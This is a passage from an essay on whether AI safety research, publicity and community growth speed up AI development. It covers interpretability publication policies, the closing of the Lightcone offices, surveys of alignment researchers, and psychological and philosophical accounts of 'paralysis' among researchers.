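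Ten months later, two of Hyena's creators helped show what was wrong with it in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which compared 17 language models of various designs and sizes trained on the same data. The transformers predicted text better, and 82 percent of their average lead came from the 6.4 percent of tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the passage. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

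Hyena had passed the recall exercises because they were too easy. They tested recall of one item at a time from a small set of symbols, while real text often requires several recalls at once, over different distances and from a huge vocabulary. The exercises borrowed from interpretability had therefore helped make a weak design look strong. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder exercise and used it to find a fix. When they let the text determine how information moved in fewer than a tenth of the layers, a similar design outperformed their transformer.

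Hyena therefore shows that interpretability can inspire capabilities research, but gives little reason to think that publishing the interpretability work brought AGI closer. Researchers have used later versions of Hyena to model DNA, where sequences are extremely long. The influence of these versions on the leading language models is harder to judge because companies keep many of their designs secret. LawrenceC commented on the case study that, as far as they knew, no idea inspired by interpretability had produced a real advance that lasted as models grew. Hyena's creators might also have developed it without Anthropic's paper, since computer scientists had been studying this kind of recall since 1969.

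LawrenceC added that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. So few ideas for improving models still work in larger models that a handful of failures is weak evidence about the next idea, and a single success could matter a great deal.

### Three rules and one result

Suppose a small safety group finds a low-compute way to map which parts of a language model carry information across long documents and which do nothing. Other safety researchers could use the map to look for hidden reasoning, and an AI company could use it to remove the idle parts and process long documents with, say, 10 percent less computing.

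Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the company published in 2022, would probably make this a secret. It has three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know, and the list always includes the company's "infohazard coordinator", who was its chief executive, Connor Leahy.
- Private: named groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation.
- Public: anyone may know.

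Under Conjecture's policy, any project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as a secret. Making it private requires the agreement of everyone on the project and the coordinator. Making it public requires everyone on the project to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering people such as Yudkowsky and Christiano as these outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including an executive, loses their job.

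Conjecture's policy limits who knows a secret because each additional person raises the risk of a leak. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 77 percent in a group of five but only 21 percent in a group of 30. This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but it explains why Conjecture wanted to keep some projects secret even from its own staff.

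Under these rules, the safety group could give the map to a few trusted organisations, but a single member could block publication. The word "conceivably" could cover nearly all of interpretability. Conjecture did tell staff that they could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and was very unlikely to advance capabilities. But most of the policy is about who may know a dangerous idea, with much less guidance on deciding which ideas are dangerous.

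Byrnes would apply his rule here, which is to keep quiet about anything that others are bound to discover on the way to AGI until they publish it. AI companies have good reason to look for wasted computing, so suppose they would find the idle parts within a year. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he imagined a fellow safety researcher objecting that they could do good work with the withheld information. He would tell them to work on something else in the meantime, or to plan for each possible answer. He thought there were plenty of other useful projects, and cited a list of 200 in interpretability alone.

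His rule settles less than it seems to. If companies would find the result in a year anyway, publishing now gives both them and safety researchers an extra year to use it. If companies would find it in a month, both groups gain only a month. So if a discovery is inevitable, the decision matters less, but that doesn't show which choice is better. Waiting is right if safety researchers have other work nearly as valuable, or if the idea is mainly useful for building AGI.

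Byrnes himself warned in the same essay that researchers will be desperately short of time once AGI is close. Waiting to publish an idea pushes the work that depends on it into that period. His rule also gives no guidance on results that companies might never need. Companies have built very capable models without understanding them, so an interpretability result with no commercial use might never be published.

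A researcher who publishes by default would release the map unless there was a specific reason not to. Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. The map improves understanding, so it passes this test. Instructions for removing the idle parts would fail it, so the group could leave them out. A good engineer might still work them out from the map, but would first have to notice the paper and then spend time on it.

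Conjecture would restrict the map, Byrnes would probably hold it back for a year, and Nanda would probably publish it. For a result like this, it seems best to publish the map without the instructions, after a few experienced people have spent a week or two looking for uses the group has missed. The saving is modest and companies would soon find it themselves, while outside safety researchers might not. If the saving were 90 percent, Conjecture's caution would make much more sense.

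### What it costs to hold results back

Conjecture acknowledges in its own policy that most ideas are valuable only if people share them, and calls 99 percent of ideas "brain food". Researchers who expect to publish also explain and check their work more carefully, as Hobbhahn and LawrenceC pointed out, and readers can then find any remaining mistakes.

Secrecy may hurt interpretability more than most fields because part of its output is software. A commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability to early cars and to the programming libraries behind modern AI, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them and complained. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time in exchange for everyone having good tools for inspecting models. Someone who believes that one big insight will solve interpretability has less reason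 to accept that exchange.

Secrecy also makes it hard to avoid duplicated work. In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee hears a stranger describe an idea related to a secret project. The employee is allowed to listen but not to discuss the project or its ideas until the approval process has finished. The stranger could spend the next six months on an experiment that Conjecture has already run.

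The approval process can be slow. One commenter predicted that outside advisers would take months over decisions that should take days, and that projects would stall waiting for the coordinator. The commenter wanted deadlines for answers and a second person who knew every secret, so that Leahy would have someone to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

Withholding research makes hiring harder because newcomers need public work to show employers, and academics need publications to keep their jobs. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wrote that colleagues there published many capabilities papers and might switch to interpretability if it were interesting or prestigious. The mathematician expected them to choose interpretability topics that also helped capabilities, but this still seemed like an improvement. They would be hard to recruit into a field where they were asked not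 to publish.

Conjecture worried that secrecy would strain its staff, most of whom were young immigrants who socialized largely with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about projects. Its policy suggests giving everyone some work that isn't secret, and perhaps letting them tell a trusted friend roughly what a project is about. It also says that, by default, the company should avoid hiring people who find secrets difficult, which further narrows the choice of researchers.

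Publication decisions are also hard to learn from. Withholding a result produces no evidence about what publishing it would have done, and publishing one produces very little, because most results have no large effect and a few have enormous ones. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC warned that five harmless publications do not make a sixth, more important one safe. So more experience would probably do little to relieve the stress Byrnes felt about these choices.

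Beginners seem to suffer most from this fear and to have the least reason for it. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC wrote that people trying to enter the field are sometimes "paralyzed" by the thought that their project might be an infohazard. Nanda often saw newcomers without mentors who were "very stressed about this". He told them to relax, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough in capabilities. These accounts are some of the clearest testimony that the fear affects real people, and they come from researchers who took the danger seriously enough to write about it.

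### What the field does now

Most people in the field seem to have settled on publishing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), made public in January 2025 and published in a journal that September, describes at length what the field still needs to solve. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and Apollo Research, the safety organisation that Hobbhahn co-founded, worked on it. Nanda and Casper contributed, as did Bushnaq, who had called in 2023 for stronger habits of secrecy and more confidentiality agreements. Bushnaq may not have changed his mind, since a list of unsolved problems is much safer to release than the solutions, but the paper does invite anyone to work on those problems.

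Anthropic has said that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. This approach is close to what Hobbhahn and LawrenceC recommended.

The evidence that interpretability has improved models is a little stronger than it was in 2023, but how strong depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include research on unusually large values inside models and on "attention sinks", words that receive a lot of a model's attention without contributing much meaning. The essay also says that much of this work was informal analysis mixed with trial and error, unlike the structured methods most interpretability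 researchers use. One can fairly argue that engineers would have studied these problems anyway, which would make the examples weaker evidence that mechanistic interpretability is dangerous.

The main effect of interpretability research on capabilities may be indirect, through how it shapes people's thinking about AI systems. In the comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, an October 2024 post, one person doubted that anyone had ever used interpretability to improve capabilities much. Another replied that the work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had shaped how a huge number of people think about AI systems, and compared its influence to that of a good algebra textbook. The first person thought the most useful intuitions came from elsewhere and asked for an example. This kind of influence is almost impossible to measure, and keeping the occasional risky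 result private would not prevent it.

Interpretability research could also speed up AI by training people. A commenter argued that many young researchers choose interpretability partly because it prepares them for well-paid engineering jobs, and that AI companies support it partly for that reason. Another commenter accepted that some researchers might later switch to engineering but doubted that companies hired them with that in mind. If the first commenter is right, interpretability may speed up AI more through the people it trains than through its papers.

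Some companies now openly want to use interpretability to build better products. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* looks forward to "intentionally designed systems" in place of powerful but unreliable ones. Goodfire sells interpretability, so its optimism is weak evidence that the methods work, but it shows that people will pay to find out whether they do. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the field to move faster because models were advancing quickly. He also noted that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used to make them. Explaining a model could therefore help a company sell it without making it more capable.

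If interpretability becomes valuable, companies will have a commercial reason to stop publishing it, just as Anthropic already withholds evidence about the pace of its research. Soares wanted to keep findings away from people trying to build more powerful models, but a company that withholds its findings can still use them to build such models, while safety researchers elsewhere can't use them.

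## Holding back from public warnings and from growing the community

Some people who fear AI have worried that talking about it in public, or recruiting others to work on its dangers, would make powerful AI arrive sooner. A public warning usually contains no technical secrets, but unlike an interpretability result, it can't be withheld from people who want to build more powerful AI.

### How a warning could speed up AI

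The usual warning is that AI could soon become extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could kill everyone. The first claim is easier to understand and believe, and someone who accepts only that claim has a good reason to start building AI. Investors hear about an enormous market, and governments hear about a technology they must get before their rivals. One person who wanted others to spread the warning had seen this happen in several significant cases, but declined to name them.

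Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* collects some testimony that safety advocacy may have sped up AGI. Physicist Michael Nielsen wrote on Twitter in 2021 that many of the most talented people he knew working on AGI had become interested partly through arguments about safety. He thought this had probably "meaningfully accelerated progress toward AGI" and done little to make it safer. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy repeated the claim on a podcast without endorsing it, and said he had not seen effective altruists grapple with it much. Nielsen's evidence was limited to people he knew, and some of them might have gone into AI anyway.

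Recruiting people to work on AI risk could backfire in the same way, because some of the recruits will end up building AI. Thomas Kwa once estimated that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If so, each person who joins capabilities work speeds it up a tenth as much as each person who joins safety work speeds that up. If AI arriving a day sooner is as bad as losing a day of safety progress, a recruiter does more good than harm as long as fewer than ten people go into capabilities for each one who goes into safety. If it is ten times as bad, as Christiano guessed, the limit falls to one.

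### Advice against publicity before 2023

People on LessWrong were discussing this fear long before ChatGPT. The person who started the thread *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk* noted that governments did not yet have large AI teams "hoovering up all the talent", and feared that news of the danger could start an arms race. Worried people could work in secret, tell only those close to building AGI, or tell everyone. A reader liked the idea that world leaders might find AGI too ridiculous to race for, and wrote, "Maybe we want the issue to remain largely a laughingstock."

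Another reader thought the danger was small because so many people were already interested in AI. The first writer replied that few of them were thinking about AGI. A self-described AI researcher complained that groups worried about AI were recruiting smart people who might otherwise have helped to build AGI. That is a reason to recruit for anyone who fears AGI, since each such person strengthens safety research and weakens capabilities research.

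*AGI and Mainstream Culture* raised a similar worry about films. As long as people associated AGI with *The Terminator*, they would find it laughable, but if they began to take it seriously, they might see a contest to take over the world. The paper presented this argument as uncertain. One person replied that it was "incredibly weak", because campaigners were mostly publicising the risk, and leaders who understood the risk might cooperate instead of racing. Someone else pointed out that the atomic scientists' warnings had not prevented the nuclear arms race.

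These people were thinking aloud, and had little power to keep anything quiet. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had more influence, and its public reasons for caution were different. In its 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky warned that drawing more attention to AI risk could do harm. He thought exaggerated press coverage might lead to premature regulation, which could slow down useful AI systems or drive research abroad. It might also make AI researchers hostile to the subject. He feared that publicity would slow AI down too early, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it would speed AI up.

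Karnofsky had no such doubts about growing the field, and one of his main aims was to get more people with technical backgrounds thinking about the risks. He and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and held 25, meeting fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But not everyone around the funder shared his public reasoning, and the speakers at the confidential talk in 2018 worried about attracting the wrong kind of interest in AI.

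Others thought it was too early for policy outreach on AI. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Freitas-Groff (2017) gave several reasons against it, including that working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900. But Freitas-Groff had reservations, because early work on regulation and on coordination between the main developers could be useful later.

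### Grace's case for slowing AI down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked why the people around her took care not to speed AI up themselves but hardly considered trying to slow everyone else down. In 307th's terms, they accepted individual withdrawal but neglected voluntary coordination and government enforcement, which are more likely to work.

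She thought they were applying a double standard. Some of them had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet they thought persuading a lot of people not to build a dangerous one was hopelessly ambitious.

Grace listed ten arguments she had met against slowing AI. Several were about losing a race to less careful people, and others were about ignorant regulators or the difficulty of convincing anyone. Friendship also mattered, because people may feel that campaigning for a slowdown would betray their friends in AI. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) had recently carried Scott Alexander's comparison of AI to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Grace answered the concern about friends by saying that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that many of them were worried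 too.

She did not list the fear that publicity would speed up AI. This is weak evidence, because she admitted that she saw only a small part of a large community, but it suggests that worried people kept quiet more because they expected to fail or make enemies than because of that fear.

Her main reply was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and countries reached this point without much explicit coordination. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

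She also doubted that countries must race. In one of her models, building AI costs a country one unit. If either country builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive and only one of them has built AI, it takes ten units from the other. The first country's average results are:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country builds | −6 | −1 |
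| Country holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a country should build regardless of what its rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, and should never build if that chance is above 90 percent.

In the same model, a warning can help or hurt. If it raises a government's estimate of the danger from 20 to 50 percent, the government no longer gains by building alone. But if the warning also persuades the government that the prize is worth twenty units, building alone brings an average gain of four, and it should race whatever its rival does. The effect of a warning therefore depends on whether people are more impressed by the danger it describes or by the prize.

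Carlsmith, who has returned to this question since joining Anthropic, agrees that two countries might each prefer to go slowly if both understand the danger, but he adds that a country that does not believe in the danger may race regardless. Karnofsky, who has also joined Anthropic, thinks the same is true of many developers. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that some do not believe in the risks and others may be willing to take them, so little would change if safety-minded people withdrew. If he is right, warnings could do more than withdrawal, because they might persuade the developers who do not believe in the risks.

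Grace thought that persuading people was easier than her friends assumed. She had talked about AI risk with many Uber drivers and with her therapist, and a make-up artist had given her a long speech about the dangers. She guessed that the firmest sceptics were intellectuals who already knew people who were worried about AI. These are only anecdotes, and people who agree in conversation may not act on it. Grace tentatively favoured trying to slow AI down, but mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

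### The closing of the Lightcone offices

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had its main office at the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, which closed on 24 March 2023. Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, had opened them in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, 500 to 600 people, including guests, used them at some point, and about 100 had more or less permanent access. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. Including about $75,000 a year of staff time, the offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year.

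The closure was only partly a case of people giving up useful work because they feared speeding up AI. Oliver Habryka had told members he suspected that the community had shortened timelines a lot, but he gave many other reasons, mainly that he had lost trust in the movement the offices served. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. Habryka thought the dishonesty behind it was not far from normal for the movement, and he no longer wanted to "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

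He also shared a list of worries he had written in October, before FTX collapsed. About five of its seventeen points concern speeding up AI, including RLHF, safety research that looked just like capabilities research, and talk of alignment that made people excited about AGI. Others are about aggressive recruitment, social hierarchies and the difficulty of thinking clearly in Berkeley. He suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle become more professional and less like the one he had enjoyed.

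Habryka did not want people to say less about AI. In the same list, he wrote that the community should probably try to delay AI, even if this meant conflict with the companies. He complained that influential people kept asking him to delete posts or threaten their authors, including some who had written that OpenAI did not seem to take alignment seriously. By his account, these requests usually came from concern for reputation, so they had little to do with worry about speeding up AI.

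His colleague Ben Pace had more practical reasons. Lightcone had bought a hotel nearby, and running two sites took too much time. Many people came for two and a half months as part of a training programme, but he would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and invest in a few of the best. He was disappointed that so few new projects had come from people meeting at the offices. He also disliked the growing number of careerists, and feared that companies like FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit most from what Lightcone provided.

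Some readers did not see how Lightcone's offices had caused any of this. One had come away from the offices with a strong impression that shortening timelines was bad, and asked how they could have helped anyone found another AI company. This reader also argued that a harmful movement can still contain useful projects. Another suggested that Lightcone could have just kept out the people it disapproved of.

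Pace replied that the offices were for the whole community, and Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. He compared himself to someone in a well-run department of a company whose product was unethical. Habryka, asked what harm the movement was still doing, said that "a huge component" of the offices had been causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is the most direct evidence in this case that growing the community helped AI companies, but Habryka did not say how many people had gone or whether they did safety work there.

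The closure does not look much like paralysis. Pace thought the offices were worth the money until the end and wanted to move on to something better. Habryka was unsure whether he was helping at all and wanted time to think. The team then turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and other events. When a reader asked whether this was just a more luxurious version of the offices, the reply was that Lighthaven charges for most things, attracts people from outside the community and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents. So Lightcone kept bringing people together but chose them more carefully. Fear of accelerating AI contributed to the decision to close, though the loss of trust after FTX might have been enough without it. The closure was hardest on those who worked in the offices, including three organisations that had about eight weeks to find somewhere else.

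### After the public letters of 2023

In the month the offices closed, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After that, it was much harder to argue for keeping AI risk out of the news, and MIRI soon made public warnings its main work.

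No leading company paused after the letters, and Elon Musk, who had signed the first one, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring a decent slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, and their companies carried on developing AI. This counts against her guess, although signing one sentence is much easier than giving up a lead, and some signers may not have been very convinced of what they signed.

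Some supporters of the campaign began to worry that it had succeeded too soon. If dangerous systems were still many years away, the public might lose interest before they arrived. A reviewer later called Grace's essay one of the most important posts of 2022, but was uneasy about alliances with people who opposed AI for other reasons, since allies tend to blur their beliefs together.

Advocates of outreach usually complain that the community said too little. Wilson argues that AI safety groups neglected the public and failed to use the concern that already existed. In a finding Wilson cites from the research group Rethink Priorities, American adults thought AI might well become more intelligent than people and saw some risk that it could cause extinction within 50 years, but they generally expected it to do more good than harm. Wilson takes this as a reason to campaign harder, but it also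 shows that people can accept both claims in the warning and still want the technology.

Carlsmith wants serious work on ways to restrain AI, but he disagrees with advocates who want the community to abandon nearly all technical safety research for campaigning. He also fears that badly judged efforts could cause a backlash or split people along political lines without making anyone safer. He and Wilson disagree about how the community should spend its time, but neither wants worried people to keep quiet for fear of speeding up AI.

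### Who heard the warnings

It is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Investment and rivalry grew quickly after 2022, but investors could see that AI was powerful by trying the product themselves, without hearing any warnings. Public concern grew for the same reason, as MIRI's chief executive acknowledged. By 2026 there were clearer signs of support for restraint, including the open letter from AI company employees and the attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Both came from inside the industry, at a time when AI was visibly advancing, so years of earlier warnings can explain only part of that support.

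The evidence that warnings sped AI up comes mostly from an earlier period and a small audience. Nielsen's friends were talented technologists, and the people who helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started were founders and rich investors. They heard about AGI when few others took it seriously, and they had the skills or money to build it. Most voters and officials who hear a warning today can't build AI, but they can support limits on it. Most of them have already heard that AI is powerful, but they may not have heard about the danger.

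This makes the fear of publicity more reasonable for 2012 than for 2023, and more reasonable for a private dinner with investors than for a newspaper article. Governments are an exception, because they can fund AI as well as restrict it, and a warning about a rival's progress may push them towards funding it. The person who started the old LessWrong thread was drawn to telling only people who were close to building AGI. Those people were the most able to act on the news that AGI was worth building, so the plan was less careful than it sounded.

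## How common the paralysis is and what might explain it

Nobody has measured how many people avoid useful work for fear of speeding up AI. In the closest survey, from spring 2024, alignment researchers gave their views on the trade-off between safety and capabilities but did not say what they had given up because of it.

### What the surveys found

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research of its own, recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through posts on LessWrong. They rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give the wording of two that matter here:

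- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

The researchers generally disagreed with both. This counts against 307th's claim, made six months earlier, that withdrawal was becoming "highly entrenched" as a principle in the alignment community. Over 60 percent of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so they didn't disagree out of indifference to how fast AI was moving. Berg and colleagues think the researchers saw capabilities work moving so fast that their own studies would hardly add to it, though this is a guess.

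The first statement is also so strict that even someone who keeps half their results private could disagree with it. So could Soares, who exempted side effects of alignment research when he asked people to stop advancing capabilities. Two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear.

AE Studio also asked the researchers to predict what the alignment community as a whole believed, and their predictions were far off. They wrongly expected their colleagues to see capabilities and alignment work as incompatible. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. In both cases they thought the community was more alarmed than the survey showed, perhaps because the most alarmed people write the most.

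This mistake could cause some paralysis by itself. A researcher may drop a project to avoid an argument with colleagues, even though most of them would have welcomed it. Nobody has checked whether this happens.

One person who abandoned AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers halfway through suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. It is also reassuring that 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. A worse problem is that a survey of alignment researchers misses people who were too worried to enter the field.

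AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists at the same time, but those findings were about causes, personality and the movement itself. Newer surveys don't help much either. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk. They estimated the danger and when AGI would arrive, and said which work needed more resources. Advocacy was among their top choices, so they were probably not very afraid of publicity, but the organisers did not ask about abandoned or unpublished research. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* polled 14 researchers and many more forum users, mostly about other matters, such as animal welfare and the risk of AI causing extreme suffering.

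### Why missing work is hard to count

The remaining evidence is anecdotal, such as the stories about MIRI's secrecy and anxious newcomers to interpretability. It cannot show whether the fear affects one beginner in five or one in a hundred.

Ideas that people decide not to pursue usually leave no record, and the people who give up the most are the hardest to find. Suppose 1,000 people consider working on AI safety. Fear of speeding up AI keeps 100 of them out of the field and leads 45 of the other 900 to drop a project. A survey of the 900 would find that the fear had affected 5 percent of them, when it had affected 14.5 percent of the original 1,000.

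Even a full list of abandoned projects would be hard to interpret. People usually have several reasons for dropping a project, and they may cite worry about timelines because it sounds better than admitting they got stuck. Some of the projects would have failed anyway, and some people will have moved on to equally useful work.

How common paralysis seems also depends on who counts as part of the community. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* asked when 307th would stop defining the community in a way that excluded people who did beneficial capabilities work. Paralysis looks much rarer if the count includes everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who is worried about AI.

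A better survey would ask whether people had dropped or withheld a particular project in the past year mainly because they worried it might speed up AI, and what they did instead. It would also need to reach people who applied for safety training or doctorates and then went elsewhere. For now, it seems safe to say only that strict avoidance was a minority view among working alignment researchers in 2024, and that the fear was common enough among beginners that experienced researchers kept noticing it.

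### Loss aversion, fear and omission bias

In the comments, 307th offered Byrnes three psychological explanations that the essay had left out. The first was loss aversion, in which the fear of making AI risk worse is stronger than the pleasure of reducing it. The second was status quo bias, because doing something about AI, especially capabilities work, seems to make people responsible for the problem. The third was that frightened people judge probabilities badly. They readily believe that a single capabilities paper will bring disaster closer but doubt that a worried researcher inside an AI company makes the risk more credible, although both effects are equally indirect.

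307th gave no experimental evidence, but psychologists have studied all three. Loss aversion is the best measured. Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates of it in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Most of those studies involved money, and nobody knows whether the same figure applies to existential risks.

If it does, loss aversion alone would not stop much safety research. In Christiano's more pessimistic estimate, the harm safety researchers do by accident is 10 percent of the good they do. Someone who counts harm double would put it at 20 percent and still find the research well worth doing. But if fear also makes the harm look twice as likely and the benefit half as likely, the figure rises to 80 percent, and a slightly more anxious person would give up. 307th's third explanation may therefore matter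 more than the first.

The idea that fear contributes to the paralysis has some support. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people made more pessimistic judgements about risk than angry people did. But they did not study AI researchers, and a pessimistic judgement about AI could still be correct.

What 307th called status quo bias is closer to omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. In a 1991 experiment, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders the dish himself and the player says nothing. People tended to think the recommendation was worse, although the player wanted the same result in both versions.

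When Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in 2020, those who read about the recommendation judged the player more immoral by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 to 0.47). Two years later, Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. With an effect of that size, a random person judging the act will be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

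That is a moderate effect, and it was weaker for people's own decisions than for their judgements of morality and blame. Some signs also suggested that journals had favoured positive results. Omission bias might therefore explain why people in the community criticise someone who joins OpenAI more than someone who does nothing about AI, but whether it explains why anyone turns the job down is less certain.

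Omission bias would also fit Katja Grace's complaint that people who took care not to speed up AI hardly considered slowing anyone else down. If they had cared only about when AI would arrive, they would have valued a day's delay equally whether it came from stopping someone else's project or dropping their own. But many of them also thought that slowing others down was hopeless, which would produce the same behaviour without any bias.

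Personality may partly explain the paralysis. AE Studio found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, or sensitivity to negative emotion, and that fewer than 15 percent were strongly inclined to take risks. The company suggested that these traits might keep people from bold work. AE Studio could predict researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values better than chance, but the best predictor of support for a pause was how much they valued liberty. These findings don't show that researchers who scored higher on neuroticism avoided more projects.

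All these explanations assume that the person is making a mistake. But someone who accepts Soares's model, in which the most important safety work takes decades, can calmly weigh up a capabilities job and turn it down. 307th would see the same refusal as a symptom of fear. An outsider would have to know what the person believed about timelines to tell whether the refusal came from calculation or fear.

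Byrnes also raised the possibility that some people follow a rule like the doctor's "first, do no harm", and think it wrong to contribute to a catastrophe even if they would prevent more harm elsewhere. This explanation doesn't require them to have misjudged any probabilities. He added that someone who builds AGI on weekdays and campaigns against it at weekends can look like a hypocrite. He said he was not taking a position on either idea.

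### The Paralysis Argument

One of 307th's readers took the rule to its conclusion, which was that people who fear AI should quit their jobs and live as hermits, because any part of the economy might somehow help AI. The reader suggested "learning to survive on pure sunlight" as a possible research priority, since even living off the land might affect the local economy.

Two philosophers had already made a serious argument of this kind about ordinary life. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, tried to show that some common moral beliefs imply that people should do as little as possible. They thought this absurd, and meant it as a problem for anyone who holds those beliefs. The argument goes as follows:

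1. Causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen.
2. The reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to bring about an equal benefit. Most people think it wrong to drive over one person on a narrow path in order to reach five who are drowning.
3. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing it. If a vial of medicine could save one person in your hands or five in someone else's, you should let the other person have it.
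4. Almost everything people do has enormous unforeseeable effects. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child is born. That child will affect other people, and so on for as long as there are people.
5. Nobody has any reason to expect these distant effects to do more good than harm.
6. Someone who sits still merely allows the future to happen, while someone who goes out causes part of it.

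It follows that people should sit still. Suppose a harm you cause counts twice as much as one you allow, and benefits count the same either way. If a trip to the supermarket eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, its score is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If staying at home allows the same numbers of deaths and rescues, its score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The trip would be justified only if its other benefits were worth at least 1,000 lives.

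MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to being paid a dollar to roll a pair of magic dice. The dice will either save a life or kill someone, and as far as anyone knows, the chances are about equal. Few people would think it right to roll them.

The most natural reply is that nobody is responsible for effects they could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before people may ignore it. Suppose there is such a threshold, and pressing a button has a slightly lower probability of killing someone. Most people would still think again about pressing it if they learned that it might kill a million people. MacAskill and Mogensen also reject the reply that only those who commit later harms are responsible for them, since it would excuse selling weapons to a dictator who could buy them elsewhere.

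Another reply is that the trip is as likely to help any particular person as to hurt them, so it makes nobody worse off in expectation and nobody has grounds to complain. Some philosophers accept this. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of a town that buys an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save more passengers. They think it would be wrong to use the ambulance even if everyone in the town is safer on average.

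The sixth step is weaker, as they partly admit. Doing nothing can sometimes cause harm, for example if an earthquake throws you on top of someone who suffocates because you stay there. They are not totally confident that their argument requires sitting still, but they suspect any alternative would be nearly as unpleasant.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) offers a less drastic way out, from the philosopher David O'Brien. The special rule against causing harm may cover only harm that people intend or use as a means. They could weigh harm they merely foresee against the benefits in the usual way. But this might permit driving over the person on the path, whose death is only a side effect of the rescue. The post also suggests that people's moral intuitions probably depend mostly on how vivid a harm is, and that distant victims don't arouse the same feeling.

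MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. An action meant to improve the whole long-term future may be allowed, because its expected benefits can be as large as its unforeseeable harms. But this is extremely demanding, since nearly everything a person does would then have to serve that purpose.

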